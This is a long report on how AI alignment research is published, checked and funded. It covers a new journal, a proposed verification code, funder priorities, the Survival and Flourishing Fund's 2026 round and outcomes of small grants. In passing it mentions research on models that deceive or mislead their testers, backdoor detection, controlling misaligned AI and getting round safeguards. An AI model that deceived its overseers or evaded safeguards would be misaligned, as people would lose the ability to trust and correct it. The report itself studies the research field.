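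Tomas could wait to post the preprint until the reviews are in. That would protect his anonymity, but he might have nothing public to show when he applies for his next grant. He could also give the submitted version a new title and a rewritten abstract. Huber and colleagues raise this idea for little-known authors but call it premature, because reviewers who knowingly accept an unknown author's paper are kinder. With a six-month grant, Tomas would probably gain more from posting at once, since his funding deadline is fixed and the harm from showing his name is uncertain.

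### A new journal for alignment research

The founders of the Alignment Journal have stopped trying to hide authors' names, which they think is hopeless now that papers appear as preprints and language models can guess who wrote them. In September 2026 they began inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Each paper must already be public under its authors' names, on arXiv or another listed server, unless the server doesn't accept that type of paper. The founders plan to charge no fees and to accept authors with any affiliation or none.

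The review is meant to work like this:

1. Editors turn away unsuitable papers and announce the rest publicly.
2. Researchers can volunteer to review a paper, and editors choose among them and other candidates.
3. The reviewers question the authors in private, without giving their own names.
4. If the journal accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. By default, the journal then names the reviewers.
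5. If the journal rejects the paper, the authors may publish the conversation, but the reviewers stay anonymous.

The founders expect to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. In one version, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. An excellent review would earn $1,500 if it arrived within two weeks and the reviewer also wrote the abstract.

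A reviewer abstract would help someone like Tomas because a funder could read what an expert thought of the work, including its flaws, not only that a journal accepted it. The organisers of ODYSSEY tried the idea at a total review cost of about $850 a paper and saw little conflict between authors and reviewers. But the trial didn't measure favouritism, and the new journal's reviewers will know whose paper they are reading.

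The journal's scope is also narrower than its name suggests. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared, such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. Mathematical theory like that of Vanessa Kosoy, one of its senior editors, is an obvious fit. The editors would probably reject Tomas's paper without review if it reported only what the detector missed in two models. They also want refutations of published results, so he would have a better chance if he could show why detectors of this kind must miss certain lies. Noor's essay on hidden reasoning would need a strong conceptual argument, because the journal is unlikely to review work on AI governance for now.

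### How often anyone checks a safety claim

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie tried to measure how often alignment papers report outside checks. The study's plan on the Open Science Framework calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers from four research areas, with two people recording whether each paper meets five yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether the paper cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

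The full study was still in progress, so the paper reports a pilot in which Navaie alone assessed ten papers. None cited an independent check. The 95% confidence interval for the share that do runs from 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice "cannot be common".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten papers. If 15% of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about one time in five. When no paper in a sample of *n* cites one, the upper end of this interval is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers and 11.4% for thirty. The full study could therefore support a much firmer claim if it also found none.

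The interval also accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. It doesn't allow for mistakes by a single assessor who has a reform to propose. The criterion can also miss later checks. If another team repeats Tomas's experiment next year and publishes its own paper, his paper will still count as unchecked unless he updates it.

Another result also depends on the choice of papers. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and all four were about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or robustness. The other six were about human feedback or interpretability. A sample with more interpretability papers would probably have produced a figure well below 40%.

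Navaie also scored eight well-known alignment papers from 0 to 2 on a set of proposed standards. In the paper's table, independent verification averages 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups, although Navaie describes it as near zero in all of them. A score of 1 means that the original team checked its work carefully but no outside replication is documented, so these papers were checked more than "near zero" implies, even if few of them had an outside check.

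### A code that asks for more checking

The proposed code, ECAISA, has eight principles. Under the first seven, researchers would share their plans and materials, report all their results, match their claims to the evidence, get independent checks, preserve their code and data, invite attempts to break their findings, and keep a list of what they don't know. The paper first describes the eighth as separating speculation from fact, but under its scoring rules authors are instead asked to explain how decision-makers should use the result.

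The code asks for more as more depends on the claim:

| Type of claim | Example | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Tomas notices an odd pattern inside a model | Label guesses, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Research | He reports how many lies a detector missed | A registered plan or analysis plan, all results, and materials for a replication |
| Safety | He claims that his own new detector reduces the risk from deceptive models | Independent replication or hostile testing, a report on attempts to break it, and an audit of uncertainties |
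| Deployment | A company cites the detector to justify releasing a model | All eight principles, unless a documented safety exception applies |

The code would let researchers keep dangerous material private, share it only with vetted people or release it later, but they would have to record publicly what they withheld and why. It also proposes random audits, and a lottery to choose which of the more serious claims an outside team must verify.

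Critics will likely object that these rules would be hardest on people with no staff. Suppose Tomas made the safety claim in the table and paid another researcher to spend three weeks replicating it. At his own rate of $7,000 a month, that would cost about $4,850, or 8% of his $60,000 grant, before computing costs. If he wanted to withhold a dangerous prompt, he would also need a committee with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. A company could sometimes use its own safety team in place of the expert, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for a safety claim.

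Navaie accepts that the rules could entrench large organisations and proposes paying for the extra work. Funders would set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for outside verification, and public-interest programmes would supply computing credits. Conferences and journals would help authors prepare their code and data. Without that support, a conference that enforced the rules could exclude the researchers who most need a way to prove themselves. Unknown authors who received it might benefit, because reviewers could rely on a documented replication and not only on the author's reputation.

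No trial has yet tested whether papers written under the code are more reliable, and Navaie says the code should not count as a validated intervention until one has. Tomas already meets most of the requirements for a research claim, since he registered his plan and published the code for his experiment. If he can't afford a replication, he could offer to run another independent researcher's experiment in exchange for a check of his own. Both should disclose the swap, because each would have a reason to go easy on the other.

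## How funders steer what gets studied

Once somebody has checked his result, Tomas has to choose a next question that a funder will pay for. Funders can influence his choice without telling him what to do. They publish lists of topics, pick the reviewers for proposals, approach some researchers themselves and decide how long a grant lasts.

### Lists of wanted topics

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research covered 21 areas, including a group about models that mislead the people testing them. Tomas's deception detector would have fitted easily, but a study of how pensioners come to rely on chatbots probably would not have.

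A list of open problems can also bring in people from other fields. The UK AI Security Institute organised its Alignment Project agenda partly by academic discipline, with sections on complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A game theorist can read the game theory section to see which problems suit her methods.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, lists initiatives that Coefficient would like someone to start. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. BlueDot has a similar list for its Seed Grants. In November 2026 all ten projects on it were about biosecurity, though BlueDot said AI safety projects were coming. A newcomer without a project of their own could easily leave AI safety for biosecurity.

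Topic lists also expire. Schmidt Sciences ran three AI safety calls in 2026, on the science of trustworthy AI, on interpretability and on multi-agent safety (how AI systems behave when they interact). The last one closed in August, and by November the foundation had no AI safety call open. A researcher who saw the multi-agent call in June and spent three months learning game theory before applying would have missed the deadline.

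### Looking for grantees or waiting for applications

Six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, just under 8% of the table's total of roughly $1.85 billion and about the same share as in 2025. Funders award some of the rest through calls on fixed topics, but much of it goes to projects that their own staff looked for.

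A funder that waits for applications can receive proposals from strangers on topics its staff had never considered. When a funder looks for grantees itself, the topics depend more on whom the staff know and what they already think is important. Macroscopic, for example, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. It finds most of its grantees through its own research and doesn't answer most proposals, so an unknown researcher who sends it a good idea about AI welfare may never learn whether anyone read it.

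Looking for grantees has advantages too. A funder can approach people who have no reason to read AI safety funding pages, such as Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. Coefficient is giving $10 million for an institute he is establishing. A funder can also notice that nobody is working on a problem, which it can't learn from applications alone.

The largest funder also affects smaller ones. An evaluator in SFF's 2026 round who posts on LessWrong as Zach explains that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's money, is often happy for other funders to skip organisations it already funds in full. The smaller funders can then support good projects that Good Ventures leaves out. This spreads the money more widely, but it means the smaller funders set their priorities partly by what Coefficient doesn't fund.

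### The tastes of evaluators and regrantors

When one person controls a budget, their interests matter more than any published list of priorities. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers for the platform's July 2026 round: Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS; Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor; and Gavin Leech, co-founder of Arb Research. Leech was looking for critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas". An applicant with a critique of a famous safety paper would have had an obvious reviewer to write for in Leech, unlike one with a long mathematical proof.

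Some regrantors work for AI companies. Evan Hubinger, one of Manifund's first regrantors, was a safety researcher at Anthropic. Such a regrantor knows which problems engineers face with the newest models and can spot a technique that has already failed, but may also find their own company's methods more natural than the alternatives. A researcher whose study could embarrass a regrantor's employer might choose not to apply, a decision that would not appear in grant records.

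Some evaluators also judge applications for more than one funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz among its evaluators. According to the fund, Mowshowitz served again in 2025, alongside Nate Soares. All three are among the fifteen confirmed evaluators at Lightcone Commons, a newer platform. The overlap could be larger, because six of SFF's evaluators in 2024 and three in 2025 stayed anonymous. An applicant who failed to interest these evaluators at SFF may be judged by them again at Lightcone Commons.

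### What a short grant can pay for

Small grants suit research on models better than research on people. Suppose Noor, the philosopher, wanted to know whether people trust a chatbot more after using it for a month. Paying 300 people $20 an hour to use it for an hour a week over four weeks would cost her $24,000. She could instead ask a language model to play 300 users and collect 20 replies from each. At 25 cents a reply, that would cost $1,500.

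Tomas's six-month budget of $60,000 includes $11,400 for computing power and model access. That would cover the simulated study several times over, but the one with real people would cost twice what he has. The simulation might give the wrong answer, though, because a model playing a pensioner may not come to trust a chatbot the way a pensioner does.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human participants. Researchers from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. The main barriers they reported were lack of time, funding and access to participants. Bo and colleagues add that randomised trials are becoming more common but remain rare because they cost so much.

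A large trial is even harder to fund. Paying participants alone could have cost about $477,000 in the biology-novice trial, and the Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000.

Short grants also make it harder to study people than to study models. A researcher can rerun an experiment on a model overnight, but one who studies people has to get ethical approval, recruit participants and wait for them to finish. On a six-month grant, a two-month delay in recruitment could leave that researcher with no results to show the next funder.

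More money would remove only some of these barriers. The survey also found that technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than their colleagues did and worked across disciplines less often. Some respondents described pressure from mentors and institutions, or doubted that particular methods produce valid evidence. If technical researchers judge the grant applications, a larger budget may still go to experiments on models.

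Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and about 71% of their respondents worked in universities. The interviewees had probably volunteered because they already cared about this kind of research. The study was open to independent researchers, but its results mostly describe academics, who at least have an employer to help with recruitment and ethics review.

### From paying people to founding organisations

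In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers new organisations $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and $20 million to over $200 million to grow. Five days earlier, Coefficient had handed its career-transition programme over to BlueDot.

Staffing probably explains some of this change. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety. If they give away $1 billion this year, each has to place about $13 million. In grants of $60,000, that would mean about 220 grants per person, or nearly one every working day. If each person instead gave the money to two or three organisations, they would have time to examine each one.

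Coefficient's published grants fit this explanation. For 2025, it lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its main AI fund, an average of about $1.7 million. For 2026, it had listed 75 grants worth $240.6 million by mid-October, an average of $3.2 million. The comparison is inexact because Coefficient adds some grants to the list months late, and some small ones may still be missing. But the database also leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

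Other funders encourage people to start organisations too. BlueDot runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco that offers up to $200,000 to people whose pitch it backs. Halcyon Futures says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants for one person's research but rarely does. Only two of the 115 recommendations in its 2026 list are under an individual researcher's name. James Payor's research would get $207,000 and Petr Salaba's $26,000, together about 0.4% of the total amount recommended. A third recommendation, $500,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, also looks like support for a small group around one researcher.

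An organisation needs a subject that will keep several people busy for years and that its founder can explain to new staff and donors. Testing models for dangerous abilities is a good fit because new models keep appearing. A mathematician working alone on an unusual question doesn't need a board or a hiring plan, and may be worse off with them.

Founding more organisations could still help with studies on people. Active Site could run the biology trial because it had a laboratory, a team and enough money. If Project Tailwind paid for an organisation that recruited participants for other researchers, Noor could buy the 1,200 hours she needs without setting up anything herself. Independent researchers could gain this kind of support while losing another.

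### How much depends on one funder

The amounts in Manifund's table for 2025 add up to about $566 million. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72%. The other listed funders together gave about $157 million, less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution in 2026.

Coefficient's share depends on what counts as AI safety. Its $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. If none of that had gone to AI, its share would fall to 67%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts SFF's spending on AI at about $29 million out of $34.33 million, with some of the rest going to biosecurity, longevity and fertility. Excluding SFF's non-AI spending would raise Coefficient's share by about a percentage point.

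Double counting makes little difference for 2025. The $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund may appear in both rows, but it is only 0.3% of the total. Missing grants probably matter more. In September 2026 Coefficient said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Its public list totals only $324.3 million for its main AI fund, which also covers other work. A reasonable estimate of Coefficient's share is between two-thirds and three-quarters.

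Manifund forecasts that Coefficient's share of the total will fall to 54% in 2026, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis expect to give much more. Coefficient's own giving would still more than double. These forecasts are rough, and Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. The funders' donors also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 recommendations and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

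When one funder supplies most of the money, its refusals have consequences that a small funder's would not. If Coefficient's staff are unimpressed by a subject, a researcher may find $50,000 elsewhere but will struggle to build a group of ten people. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* suspected that Good Ventures would not support right-of-centre policy work in the US. Without criticising the donor's choice, the commenter argued that a funder so important to the field should be open about what it won't fund. Someone who cares about an excluded subject could then plan accordingly, perhaps by taking a well-paid job and funding the subject themselves.

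### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows how much a funder's division of money can differ from what it announced. Since 2024, SFF has had a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track alongside its Main Track, each with its own evaluators. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), a process that seeks agreement between the political left and right can under-represent values that have become associated with one side.

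SFF calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It says that neither its fairness track nor its freedom track is meant to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general. Applicants can flag the track that suits them, but all three tracks can evaluate every eligible application.

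For 2026, SFF planned to have six evaluators for the Main Track and three for each special track. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF published the recommendations on 30 September. The table compares SFF's estimates with the totals as of 15 October, after some revisions.

| Track | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
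| Fairness | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender, the average of the evaluators | – | $10.40 million |
| **Total** | **$14–28 million** | **$63.13 million** |

The Freedom Track received about half of the money, almost eight times the upper end of its estimate. In the S-Process, funders decide how much they value letting each evaluator direct more money, so the most likely explanation is that they thought highly of that track's evaluators. If the track had three evaluators as planned, each directed about $10 million on average, compared with $2.2 million on the Main Track. A researcher who read the estimates in March and wrote mainly for the Main Track would have been writing for evaluators who each directed less money.

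This was also SFF's first round with more than one funder. Jaan Tallinn is responsible for $34.10 million of the recommendations and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. They jointly fund 70 of the 115 grants, and Tallinn alone funds the other 45. Their shares of the joint grants vary widely in the published list.

| Recipient | Main work | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting AI progress | $1,305,000 | – |
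| PauseAI Global | Campaigning for a pause in AI development | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Palisade Research | Testing dangerous AI behaviour | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $31,000 | $896,000 |
| Dovetail | Mathematical theory of agents | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |

We can't tell from these amounts how far the two men chose the topics themselves. They may have trusted different evaluators, and the process also lets funders adjust the final amounts. Tallinn publishes a list of priorities, including limits on AI development such as off-switches and liability laws, but SFF says evaluators can support other work and sometimes do. Whatever the reason for the amounts, Dovetail's grant depends almost entirely on the funder who joined this year.

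In an update on 9 September, Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, wrote that SFC had not facilitated some grants the evaluators recommended. He also wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI.

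Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company SFC takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps arrange, so it reserves the right to refuse any whose risks seem to outweigh the benefits. When people disagreed about a grant's likely effects, SFC consulted a panel of nine outside organisations. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and answered positive, negative or abstain on each.

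SFC says the panel only gave advice, but its early messages to evaluators described a body that voted on grants and could approve or veto them. SFC blames confusion inside the company, for which Ashkie takes responsibility. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but shares each organisation's answers only with its own staff and the funders.

Four of the nine organisations agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All except the Center for Human-Compatible AI also appear in the 2026 list of recommendations, for about $2.4 million in total. SFC chose organisations that work on the same subjects as the disputed grants because they would understand the risks, but they may also compete with the applicants for money and staff. Nothing suggests that any of them gave a dishonest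 opinion, but an applicant who received a negative one would still like to know who gave it.

Zach had criticised the process before the results came out. He thought SFF did substantial good, but estimated that its grants achieved only somewhat more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget. Evaluators had to enter an opinion on at least 50 applications, using software that sometimes deleted their notes. He had expected to spend 30 hours and spent far more. He also said that evaluators who put in more hours tended to get more money to direct, which would give people with free time more influence over which topics get funded.

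Another evaluator endorsed the criticism. SFF had suggested that Zach wait to write about his main concern until it settled its policy in September. SFC replied that, according to its edit log, one of his notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. It offered to help restore them, disputed some of his factual claims, and promised to interview evaluators and collect feedback once the round ended.

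On 3 October, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, three days after announcing it. SFF said it had learned after the announcement of public statements by him that were "contrary to the values of SFF". The total for the round fell by $1.45 million in the first half of October, and his removal may account for part of the drop.

A funder can reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements it finds objectionable. The effect on research depends on how clearly the funder explains the limit. If SFF said exactly which kinds of statement it would not accept, most researchers could carry on as before. But if the limit is vague, someone on a six-month grant may avoid a whole subject because it is controversial, even when SFF would not have objected.

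SFC expects to refuse more AI grants if conditions become more chaotic, and to consult the panel more often. An applicant therefore has to satisfy SFC as well as an evaluator. It would help if SFC published how many recommendations it declined each year and its general reasons for declining them.

### Whether money changes what scientists study

Funders could be paying for research that people would have done anyway. Finding out whether funding changes what researchers study requires comparing their topics before and after an offer, or comparing similar researchers on different kinds of grant. The best evidence comes from biomedical science.

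Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. He looked at which scientists applied and how close each call was to their previous work. Persuading a scientist to move even slightly from their usual topics took a substantial amount of money. But the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the cost.

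Changing topics is expensive. If Tomas had to spend two months learning a new subject before he could do anything useful, that would use $14,000 of his pay. An extra $5,000 from a funder to change topics wouldn't cover that, and he would have less to show at his next application.

Tomas has less to lose by changing topics than a medical researcher, who may have a laboratory, specialised equipment and students halfway through their degrees. He works with a laptop and a rented processor, and because he has to find new money twice a year, he reconsiders his topic more often. Funders can probably redirect independent researchers more easily than the scientists Myers studied, though Myers didn't test this.

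Funders can also change a field by influencing what newcomers study. A software engineer who has never published on safety has no old topic to give up. If the available grants all pay for interpretability, she will probably learn that. Over several years, this could matter more than getting researchers to switch topics, because so many people working on AI safety are new to it.

The length and conditions of a grant also affect what researchers study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded one group for five years, did not tie the money to one project and was lenient at the first review. The other group relied on ordinary NIH grants, which typically lasted three years, paid for a defined project and were hard to renew after a failure.

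Azoulay and colleagues estimated that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published about 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and about 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. These scientists also moved into new topics more often. More of their papers were flops too, as we would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The institute chose its scientists carefully, so they differed from the comparison group to begin with, and Azoulay and colleagues matched scientists on their earlier careers to account for this.

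Giving Tomas five years might not have the same effect. The Hughes scientists already had excellent records, well-equipped laboratories and advice from leading researchers, and nobody knows which part of the arrangement helped most. A newcomer with five years of money and no supervision might spend most of it on a bad idea. But the study does suggest that making everyone produce results within three months has a drawback. Tomas will prefer an experiment that is sure to finish, even if a riskier one could be more informative for the field.

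Evidence about companies' influence is weaker. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used the text of arXiv papers to compare research topics in companies and universities. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics, more often used methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and less often dealt with the social and ethical effects of AI. Companies may cause some of this by choosing what their employees work on, but researchers who already like large experiments may also choose to join them.

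That study is mostly about company employees and people who collaborate with them. Tomas would be in a different position if a company gave him $20,000 and no instructions. The study also predates the recent growth in AI safety funding. Its findings make it plausible that a field with many company partners will neglect some questions, but they can't show how much one company grant would change an independent researcher's work.

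### A narrow circle or a useful correction

Critics object that the same circle of people defines the problems, funds the research and judges the results. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case. It examines how knowledge is made in four places: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that these reinforce each other and all draw on ideas from effective altruism and the study of human extinction.

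On their argument, a funder can influence even someone who never receives a grant. Suppose a student reads on a forum that deceptive AI is the most urgent problem, asks a careers adviser who agrees, and enters a prize competition on the subject. By the time she applies for money, she sincerely wants to study deception. The funder doesn't need to persuade her, because the community it belongs to has already helped shape her views.

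Bo and colleagues cite criticism, including earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, that close ties to these movements have made AI safety ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out. They add that the field has since broadened to include subjects such as technical governance. Ahmed and colleagues can describe how the parts of the community support each other, but this kind of study can't measure how many projects would have been different under other funders. Their study is also too early to cover Lightcone Commons, the OpenAI Foundation's programme or SFF's second funder.

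SFF's tracks are partly an answer to this kind of criticism. Two of its Fairness Track evaluators in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, have written about the division between AI safety and AI ethics, and would not simply have repeated the Main Track's choices. The Fairness Track received $8 million in 2026, twice the top of SFF's estimated range, although the Freedom Track received almost four times as much.

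The largest recipients are harder to describe as outsiders. The biggest recommendation in SFF's 2026 list, about $3.7 million, is for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lightcone Commons. Its head, Oliver Habryka, helped develop the S-Process. Lightcone may well deserve the money, and Zach thought its new platform would be better than SFF's own process. But one organisation now runs the forum where many researchers discuss their ideas, a platform that evaluates their applications, and projects that compete for the same donors' money.

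Funders reply that they correct an existing bias, because companies neglect important problems. In their 2024 count of company papers, Delaney and colleagues found almost none on multi-agent safety, model organisms or safety by design, which supports the funders' claim for the period covered. Those subjects would have stayed small if philanthropists had copied the companies' priorities.

Some money has since gone to these gaps. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. SFF recommended $1,019,000 for Dovetail's theoretical research and $207,000 for Payor's work on the foundations of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. The Corrigibility Research Fund exists because its founder thought other funders had neglected corrigibility.

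However, the partners in the multi-agent call included Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. A company that published nothing on a subject in one period can help pay for research on it two years later. This is good for the research, but it makes the old count an unreliable guide to what companies neglect now. The OpenAI Foundation also advertised for a director of a programme on formal methods, although the posting had disappeared by November.

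Funders also support work on subjects that companies have not neglected. Schmidt's other 2026 calls, for example, included interpretability, on which companies were already publishing heavily. Outsiders can still add something there, such as tests that a company would rather not run on its own methods. A funder of such work can't argue that the subject is neglected, so it should explain what the outsider will do differently.

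Funders can also leave research gaps that are unrelated to companies. Studies of people are expensive and slow, and small grants rarely pay for them. Filling the gaps in company research would not necessarily help Noor find 300 participants. Her best chance may be a funder with larger grants or a university partner who already has a pool of volunteers. Either would probably want some say in the research question.

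Someone could check the funders' claim by sorting their grants into the same eleven approaches that Delaney and colleagues used for company papers. SFF's list alone would not be enough, because SFF labels all its 2026 recommendations as general support. A researcher would have to ask the grantees how they spent that $63.13 million to find out how much of it pays for neglected research.

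## Whether small grants have paid off

Even if every grantee explained how they spent the money, someone would still have to judge whether it did any good. A small research grant can succeed in several ways. Other people may use the finding or the software. The researcher may stay in the field, or start an organisation that grows. The work may show that an approach fails, which saves others from trying it. If Tomas shows that a published deception detector misses too many lies to be useful, his grant has succeeded in that last way, even if he never works on AI safety again.

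A grant can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Someone whose project fails may still get a good job because of what they learned, and someone who reports a useful negative result may get no offers. A funder who chooses the standard after seeing the results can therefore call almost any grant a success, much as a researcher with ten measures can usually find one that improved.

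### Four grants from 2023

Manifund posts its grantees' progress reports, so anyone can compare the successes it advertises with what the grantees wrote. The table shows four of its best-documented grants.

| Grantee | Amount Manifund reports | Original purpose | Later result | Other early money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Six months testing a new approach to interpretability | Papers, a larger team and a merger into Resolution | $455,000 from SFF |
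| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Six months studying how small models represent goals | A software library on a different topic | About $26,000 more through Manifund |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | A game about what happens inside a model | A research website | $25,000 from another funder |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | Five weeks of research on AI consciousness | A paper, then a new non-profit | – |

The founders of Timaeus posted a proposal on Manifund to find out whether researchers could understand a model by watching structure form inside it during training. They expected much of that structure to appear in abrupt changes called phase transitions, and they predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

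Four months after its launch, Timaeus reported that structure did form in distinct stages in two small models. The stages were not always abrupt, so the team corrected its original idea and stopped describing them as fast transitions. This result was useful, but the team had mostly or entirely finished two of its first papers before the launch, so the grant probably paid for only part of that work.

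In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had grown from four people to eight and used its methods on models with billions of parameters. It wrote that this supported the science but did not show that the work would make AI safer. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements within 6 to 12 months.

For a later Manifund grant, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to fund four projects and received $80,680, or 12%, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). It never built the planned detector for hidden backdoors, though someone else successfully completed a similar project. It dropped a study of one way to get round a model's safeguards, and didn't publish its main work on better model tests. The remaining project, on whether training favours simple solutions, led to a position paper and a conference paper. Timaeus could hardly have finished everything with so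 little of the money it wanted, and other funders paid for much of what it did finish.

Bloom succeeded with a different project from the one he proposed. After four months, he reported that he and a collaborator had found and altered a model's internal picture of a simple grid world, and that he and another researcher had changed how a language model spelled words. But he didn't feel he could claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability, partly because he had bet on language models being harder to interpret than they turned out to be.

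Bloom then asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a newer technique that separates a model's internal activity into features people can often recognise. They agreed, and he wrote his own software for it while Neel Nanda supervised him at the training programme MATS. Manifund's account covers only $25,000 of his funding, but his transaction record shows two donations of $25,000 and several small ones, for a total of $51,400. Lightspeed Grants funded him for a further six months.

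Johnny Lin asked for money after he had built a demonstration of Neuronpedia, a game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a model respond to. On the project's Manifund page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Austin Chen of Manifund estimated that the work would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. He gave Lin $2,500 for it retroactively. Chen admired the website but had little idea whether it would help AI safety.

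Lin later dropped the game and turned the site into a research tool. By February 2024 he had used up his grants and was paying for the site himself, until the Long-Term Future Fund funded it. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone can use and adapt the code. Chen has since called the $2,500 grant one of his most prescient. He was right about Lin's ability to build things, but he did not predict the research tool. If the Long-Term Future Fund had said no, the site might have closed and the grant would look like a failure.

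Long's case has the smallest gap between a grant and its result. He planned to write a research strategy and spend more time on experiments, according to Manifund's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*. Long later called the money "absolutely clutch" and reported finishing a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' statements about themselves could help people judge the systems' moral status.

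A year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare, according to Manifund. Eleos still had only three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long in November 2025. The $7,200 clearly helped him finish a paper, but how far it led to Eleos is much less certain, since he was already an expert with good contacts.

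### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the Timaeus grant would be worth if donors could own shares in non-profits. The calculation goes like this:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new alignment non-profit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
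3. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million.
4. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of about 53 times.
5. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting programme had spent in total.

Manifund treats all donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that donors would receive the same share of the organisation each year. It considers 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The rest came from the UK AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

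The arithmetic is correct, but small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million base grant | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| Give Timaeus 10% of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Give Timaeus 50% of the credit | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Allow for later donors taking 20% a year | 27 times | $3.9 million |

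The second row matters because the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Without that $52 million, the Timaeus grant falls just short of repaying the whole programme.

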